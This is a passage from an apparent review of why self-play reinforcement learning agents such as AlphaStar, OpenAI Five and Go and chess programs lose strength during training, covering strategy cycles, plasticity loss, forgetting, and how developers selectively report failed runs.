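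In one scenario, TactiCrafter's average result against built-in opponents improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind after 15 games. In the other, it fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games. The paper attributes the difference to the second scenario depending more on the opponent's strategy. If TactiCrafter learned only by updating its records, a high learning rate or a degraded network cannot explain the decline.

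*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rules out two causes of collapse. Its agents learned Kuhn poker, a three-card game, using a lookup table of estimated action values. In one test condition, play collapsed at all nine combinations of learning rate and exploration. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3 changed the final score by at most 0.004, so a high learning rate was not the cause. Lost plasticity in a neural network was not the cause either, because a lookup table has no neurons.

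Despite these examples, strategic counter-play is not the default explanation when self-play fails. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared training methods in more than 7,000 runs on five games with hidden information. They calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each agent, which is a stricter test than any matrix of checkpoints. Methods based on fictitious play and similar ideas did no better than general-purpose methods such as PPO. But this exact calculation is feasible only in games far simpler than StarCraft II or Dota 2.

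### Networks that lose the ability to learn

*AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as a gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt to new information. The cause of this decline is unknown, so researchers often infer it from performance. Loss of plasticity is therefore a weak explanation for a falling rating without separate evidence, such as a fresh network learning more from the same games.

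One measurable symptom of plasticity loss is dormant neurons, which produce almost no output. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that fixing the training data did not eliminate them, but also fixing the targets the network had to predict reduced their number. This points to changing targets as the main source. Removing the dormant neurons did not affect the agent's performance. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says it is still unclear whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss or only accompany it.

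In self-play, a changing opponent also changes the training targets, so lost plasticity and forgetting caused by the opponent are hard to separate. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a likely example in Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds. Above a certain size, AlphaZero agents with larger networks played worse. Agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so stronger play was still possible.

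The largest network's value error on early-game positions fell, levelled off, then rose towards the end of training. Its error on late-game positions fell throughout. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening position keeps shifting as the players change, while the result of a nearly finished game is already decided. The shifting targets could then have damaged the network by making neurons dormant.

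They did not count dormant neurons or train a fresh network on the late games, so this remains a hypothesis. The network's poor fit to openings also has a simpler explanation. Many Oware games end in the same few positions, so those positions appear very often in the training data, and the larger networks fitted them at the expense of the openings.

How quickly performance declines can also help identify the cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a single agent without opponents, so counter-strategies could not have caused its declines. Loss of plasticity and overfitting to early data tended to cause gradual drops, while instability in learning the value estimate caused catastrophic ones. This instability arises when a network learns from its own estimates of later states. AlphaZero-type Go and chess programs learn from final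 game results instead, so a sudden drop in one of them needs a different explanation.

Performance can rise and fall regularly even without an opponent. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) trained single agents on a sequence of tasks that repeated several times. Agents trained with several of the methods alternately forgot and recovered tasks, and one agent became worse at a task while practising it. The paper suggests that this decline happened because the replay buffer still held data from the previous task. A self-play rating could rise and fall similarly if developers repeatedly changed settings while the buffer still held older games.

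A network with low training error may still have stopped learning. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports Go networks that got stuck and never recovered, although their training error stayed low. The networks may have lost the ability to learn, or their games may have become so similar that there was little left to learn from them.

None of these studies fully separates the two causes in self-play. AlphaStar's ablation is the best evidence on the role of opponents. Mixing in past versions as opponents raised the lowest win rate against old versions from 46% to 71%. But the ablation did not test whether the network that had forgotten could still learn as well as a fresh one.

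Two additional runs from the checkpoint before a decline can help identify its cause. In the first, the learner plays a frozen opponent. If only this run avoids the decline, changes in the opponent are the likely cause. In the second, a fresh network trains on the same games as the declining network. If the fresh network does well on games from which the old one can no longer learn, lost plasticity is more likely. Both runs need several seeds.

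### A cycle behind a rising rating

Rising skill could have hidden a strategy cycle in AlphaStar's league, and it can hide one even from a search for intransitive triples. Suppose an agent's general skill rises by 60 Elo points per checkpoint while it rotates through three styles. Each style has a 100-point advantage over the one before it, and the first has the same advantage over the third. Every checkpoint is then favored over all earlier ones, so the search finds no intransitive triple.

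| Opponent | Skill | Style | Total lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint back | +60 | +100 | +160 | 72% |
| 2 back | +120 | −100 | +20 | 53% |
| 3 back | +180 | 0 | +180 | 74% |
| 4 back | +240 | +100 | +340 | 88% |
| 5 back | +300 | −100 | +200 | 76% |

The matrix contains no intransitive triple, and ratings against a varied set of outside opponents would rise steadily. The cycle appears only as a dip in a checkpoint's results against every third earlier version, starting with the one two checkpoints back. Saving only every third checkpoint would hide the dip.

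Developers could test whether a returning style had started winning again by making the current agent play each of the three styles, so that strategy changed while skill stayed the same. DeepMind could have tried this with AlphaStar, whose networks had learned from human games to follow different opening plans.

### The documented cases

The table applies the five tests to the main cases from the eight systems. "Met" means published evidence shows what we would expect from a strategy cycle, and "not met" means the evidence supports another explanation or steady progress. The reversed-change test is met if changing the opponents helps and repairing a suspected fault does not.

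| Case | Payoff matrix | Outside opponents | Another seed | Single reversed change | Old tactic returns and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, self-play ablation | Met, but mild | Not reported over time | Not reported | Met: past opponents reduced forgetting | Not reported |
| AlphaStar, full league | Not reported for each agent | Not met: steady gains | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
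| OpenAI Five, Buyback | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not met: gradual introduction worked | Not reported |
| OpenAI Five Rerun, Divine Rapier | Not reported | Not met: general rating fell | Not reported | Not met: a ban restored progress | Not reported |
| Capture the Flag, home defence | Not reported | Not met: rating rose steadily | Not reported | Not reported | Return met; wins not reported |
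| ELF OpenGo, swings in strength | Rings not reported | Not reported whether dips coincided | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ELF OpenGo, ladder mistakes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leela Zero, stalls | Not reported | Not met: gained on ELF OpenGo | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Minigo, v5 and v7a | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported: no cause isolated | Not reported |
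| KataGo, ring attack | Not reported | Not met: old and new networks both lost | Not met: a new transformer had the weakness | Not reported | Not reported |
| KataGo, nine rounds of attack and defence | Not met: defenders usually beat old attackers | Not met: harder to beat with deep search | Not reported | Not reported | Not met: features returned, but old attacks still lost |
| Leela Chess Zero, spring 2018 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not met: rating rose after the value weight was cut | Not reported |
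| Leela Chess Zero, test40 promotions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not met: new normalisation removed the blind spot | Not reported |

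## What developers report about failed training and what they leave out

Developers have published no results for most of the tests that could show whether a strategy cycle caused a setback, usually because nobody ran them. Not running a test is different from knowing that training failed and not reporting it. Selective reporting, defined narrowly, means leaving out something that would change what a reader concludes about how often self-play fails. Abandoning nine runs and describing only the tenth fits this definition, but leaving out a network's exact size does not.

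### OpenAI Five's missing months

Berner and colleagues list OpenAI Five's surgeries by date but, according to a note under the list, exclude those they reversed because training failed. Elsewhere they mention "many unsuccessful surgery attempts" without giving a number. They say that the agent's 180 days of training took ten months because of restarts and reverts. The full run lasted 296 days, so 116 days, or 39%, are not counted in the training total.

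The list records how many iterations the run had completed at each change, so it shows roughly when this time was lost.

| Period | Days | Iterations gained | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June – 17 August 2018 | 48 | 81,820 | 1,705 |
| 17 August – 24 October | 68 | 68,290 | 1,004 |
| 24 October – 20 December | 57 | 53,130 | 932 |
| 20 December – 23 January 2019 | 34 | 7,950 | 234 |
| 23 January – 5 April | 72 | 8,885 | 123 |

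At the autumn's pace, the progress between 20 December and 5 April would have taken about 17 days, but it took 106. Slower iterations could explain part of the difference, but OpenAI's computing totals suggest a similar gap. The run had used roughly 600 petaflop/s-days by the mid-December changes, 770 when it beat OG on 13 April, and 820 nine days later. At the pace of those last nine days, the computing between mid-December and the match would have taken about a month, but it took nearly four.

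The team may have paused training, used the machines for other experiments, or trained for weeks and discarded the work. The last is plausible because the game had just changed, the agent had just taken over Buyback, and the developers went back to an earlier version whenever a new feature lowered the rating. A run built this way looks smooth no matter how often training fails, because it includes only the successful stretches.

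Berner and colleagues report that some surgeries failed and that the failures took up a lot of time, but not how many failed or whether any involved forgetting. This omission partly fits the definition of selective reporting, though OpenAI may not have had an exact count. They based their computing total on a simplified history of the run rather than a record of every change and crash, and add that AI researchers traditionally leave false starts out of such totals.

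### A prototype, a chart and some missing settings

Tian and colleagues give few details of the ELF OpenGo prototype that beat four top professionals. They trained it in April 2018 with a mixture of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's methods, and they withhold the rest because they changed the code along the way. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a failure prompted any of those changes. The omission does not hide any setback in the later main run, which is where the evidence on ELF OpenGo's regressions comes from.

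The Capture the Flag chart, which shows three of 32 behaviour clusters, is even weaker evidence of omission because Jaderberg and colleagues show all 32 at several stages of training in their supplement. Readers can check there whether other tactics also came and went.

The paper's main text is more misleading about the two professional game testers. It reports only that they won 25% of games after twelve hours of practice, while the supplement adds that they learned to win consistently on one map. Someone who read only the main text would conclude that the testers never found a reliable way to beat the agents. This omission would not affect a count of regressions, because the testers did not play earlier versions of the agents, but it would affect a count of exploitable agents.

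DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also left out settings that other teams needed. Tian and colleagues had to choose several themselves.

| Setting | What the papers left open | ELF OpenGo's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | No value for either program | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | No value for either program | 1.0 |
| Replay buffer | No size for AlphaZero | 500,000 games, as in AlphaGo Zero |
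| Policy targets after move 30 | Unclear whether they still followed the visit counts | Followed the visit counts throughout |

When several processors search the same position, virtual loss temporarily treats the line one processor is examining as a loss, so that the others look elsewhere. In matches between copies of the prototype, a copy with a virtual loss of 2.0 won 32% of its games against one with 1.0, and a copy with 0.1 won 22%. Tian and colleagues also compared exploration constants of 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best.

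The settings DeepMind did not publish probably contributed to failures in other projects, though their omission did not conceal a failure at DeepMind. Leela Chess Zero trained for months with an exploration constant of 5, which its developers later said had never really worked. Minigo's v11 run became unstable after its developers misread how AlphaGo Zero valued untried moves. Both setbacks are evidence about the effects of incomplete instructions as well as about self-play.

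### What DeepMind's researchers said on Reddit

In October 2017, David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and his colleague Julian Schrittwieser answered questions on Reddit. One person asked why DeepMind had not trained AlphaGo entirely by self-play from the beginning. Silver replied that the team's first attempts, like many similar ones in the literature, had been "quite unstable", and that they had run many experiments before AlphaGo Zero worked.

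Silver and colleagues mention such instability in the paper's main text only as a problem in earlier research. Both accounts can be true, because the paper describes the final method and the Reddit answer concerns earlier ones. But knowing about DeepMind's own unstable attempts would raise anyone's estimate of how often self-play fails. Of the omissions considered here, this one fits the definition best. Still, readers could adjust their estimate only to a limited extent, because Silver did not say how many attempts failed, what went wrong, or whether they used tree search.

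A user named gwern asked why AlphaGo Zero's training was so stable, and complained that the paper barely discussed it. Silver credited the search, which greatly improves on the network's own choice of moves before each update. He said this seemed more stable than methods that improve the policy in small steps and can forget earlier improvements. gwern still wanted an experiment comparing self-play with and without search, since the paper included one comparing network designs.

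Thomas Anthony, who had been working on almost the same algorithm, supplied some of the missing evidence in the same session. AlphaGo Zero replaced only 5% of its stored games at each iteration, which might have kept the policy from changing too quickly. Anthony's program stayed stable even when it replaced all of them. It also stayed stable without random noise in the search and without rotated copies of the board. Anthony concluded that the search itself kept training stable.

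Anthony's explanation is that search can remove a weakness before either side builds a strategy around it. Suppose a network plays badly in a certain kind of position. Without search, its opponent can learn to steer the game there and win, and the network learns the right reply only later. With search, a player considering that position also examines the replies, and may find the good one before the network has learned to aim for the position.

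This is a plausible reason Go and chess programs might cycle less than StarCraft agents. But Anthony posted no training curves, and his runs were shorter than DeepMind's. The ring attack on KataGo also shows that even a very deep search can miss a serious weakness.

### Delusions, handicaps and a returning opening

Silver also said that in the months before the 2016 match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo occasionally evaluated the board wrongly for many moves in a row, which the team called "delusions". He said the team was tempted to add more human knowledge of Go but eventually fixed the problem by relying more on reinforcement learning.

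Outsiders cannot check whether the delusions are gone, because DeepMind did not release the program. When a questioner asked for the code, Silver called it "prohibitively intricate". AlphaGo Zero may also have had the weakness that the ring attack exposed in programs of similar design. Silver told another questioner that there would always be weaknesses.

In DeepMind's tests, each major version of AlphaGo could give its predecessor a three-stone handicap and still win. In another answer, Silver warned against assuming that AlphaGo could give people the same handicap, partly because self-play had made it especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. The same concern applies to AlphaGo's self-play Elo ratings.

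One published result suggests that the problem was small among the highest-rated versions of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had learned from human games, at 4,858. That gap implies an 87% win rate, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with much longer thinking time. But the two programs used the same basic algorithm and network design, so the match does not show how well the ratings would predict results against a very different opponent.

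Silver also said that very late in training, AlphaGo Zero tried starting on the 6-4 point near a corner, then quickly went back to the more usual 3-4 point. He gave no match results that would suggest a strategy cycle, and the program may have just tried a slightly worse move and dropped it.

He sounded more confident in a later podcast. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, a Chess.com article, quotes him as saying, "You can take an algorithm, and not twiddle anything, it just works." He also predicted that AlphaZero with more computing power would beat the existing system 100–0, and that this could happen repeatedly for the rest of his life.

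Minigo's and Leela Chess Zero's developers spent months adjusting settings, which fits poorly with his remark. However, they had less information than DeepMind and, in some cases, faulty code. The predicted series of 100–0 wins would not rule out a cycle unless the newest AlphaZero also beat the older versions.

### Reasons for leaving failures out

Developers can have good reasons not to describe every failure. Explaining one may require another expensive run, and a journal article has little room for faults that were later fixed. Companies may also want to protect their software. Berner and colleagues say the cost of experiments made it impractical to investigate every detail of OpenAI Five.

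"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports unexplained failures. In one small experiment, the team varied the number of heroes available in training. The run with only five heroes did far worse than the others for its first 4,000 versions, although it should have had the easiest task. The team suspected that this run was unstable but did not investigate in detail. They could have repeated the run and published only the better result. The paper's "Bloopers" appendix is another voluntary disclosure.

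Facebook went further by releasing the games and saved networks from ELF OpenGo's main run. Outsiders can use these to look for failures the developers did not notice, which a written account would not let them do. Tian and colleagues also reported their unsuccessful extra training and concluded that the method was still not fully understood.

### Laboratories and volunteers

Volunteer projects have much less opportunity to leave out failures, because their users see each new network soon after training. Leela Chess Zero's developers publicly debated the causes of the 2018 decline while it was happening. Their discussions include mistaken explanations and repairs that did not last, which a laboratory would usually remove before publishing.

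Volunteer projects, however, rarely test their explanations properly. They need to keep donated computers busy and contributors interested, so they tend to try several fixes at once and continue with whatever seems to work. Many of their measurements also come from individual users who play a few hundred games under their own conditions. Laboratories report fewer failures, but they can run cleaner experiments on some of them, such as OpenAI's second run with the Divine Rapier banned or DeepMind's comparison of four ways to choose AlphaStar's opponents.

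Minigo's developers had Google's computing power but kept a public log, which includes the regressions in v5 and v7a. If they had described only their last run, v15, readers would have seen a strong program and no regressions.

Published papers cover only some training attempts, and some failures are described only in forum posts. During DeepMind's Reddit session, a user described training a program to play gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The program played against a pool of its past versions, which should have protected it from forgetting, but after several rounds it seemed to forget everything it had learned. The user gave no measurements, so the report is weak evidence of forgetting.

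### Choosing which runs to report

Developers can also give a false impression by choosing among training runs that differ only in their random seeds. In the GuanDan experiment by Zou and colleagues, the new training signal lowered the win rate by about half a percentage point over all ten pairs of runs. The first five pairs alone showed an improvement, and a team that stopped there could have honestly reported it.

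A paper that describes only a successful training run does not show how often training collapses. Suppose one run in three collapses, and a team starts again after each collapse until a run succeeds. The team will need 1.5 attempts on average. If nine runs in ten collapse, it will need ten, but a paper describing only the successful run would look the same in both cases.

Some self-play projects from 2025 and 2026 disclosed such results. Zou and colleagues published all ten pairs, and Singh described the faulty first version of Territory Paint Wars. The developers of a Go program trained with experience replay reported the networks that got stuck.

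Most of these studies are small, and some are mainly about the failure, so they are a poor guide to what large laboratories disclose. Sokota and colleagues came closer to full disclosure for a large system by publishing the results of games between 22 checkpoints of their Stratego program. These results make it hard to hide forgetting within a run, but they don't show how many other runs the developers started and abandoned.

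### What the gaps do to a count

Because some failures go unreported, any count of regressions is a minimum. It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate, because most developers have published only the runs they finished, not the number they started. Minigo's log comes closest to providing that number. It shows two clear regressions in 14 runs, which would be a rate of 14%, but the runs were not independent, since v7a started from one of v5's networks. The rate also depends as much on Minigo's code as on self-play.

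Gaps in reporting also distort comparisons between projects. Minigo and Leela Chess Zero account for many of the known regressions, partly because their developers documented so much. AlphaGo Zero has none on record. It may have been more stable, but its developers also published far less about their unsuccessful attempts, so the difference in counts doesn't show whether it was.

Including the missing failures could raise or lower a count of strategy cycles, or leave it unchanged. The surgeries that OpenAI reversed followed changes to the game or the network, so ordinary faults are a more likely explanation than cycles. DeepMind's unstable early attempts are more likely to have involved cycles, because researchers expected cycling when a system made small policy updates without search. But Silver's description is too brief to distinguish a cycle from the effects of a learning rate that was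 too high.

Even complete reports on the eight systems would leave a lot of uncertainty about how common strategy cycles are. If thorough tests had found no cycles in any of the eight, and the eight were a random sample of large self-play systems, the true share that cycle could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because people mostly write about systems that ended up playing well. A system that cycled until its developers gave up would probably not be among the eight.
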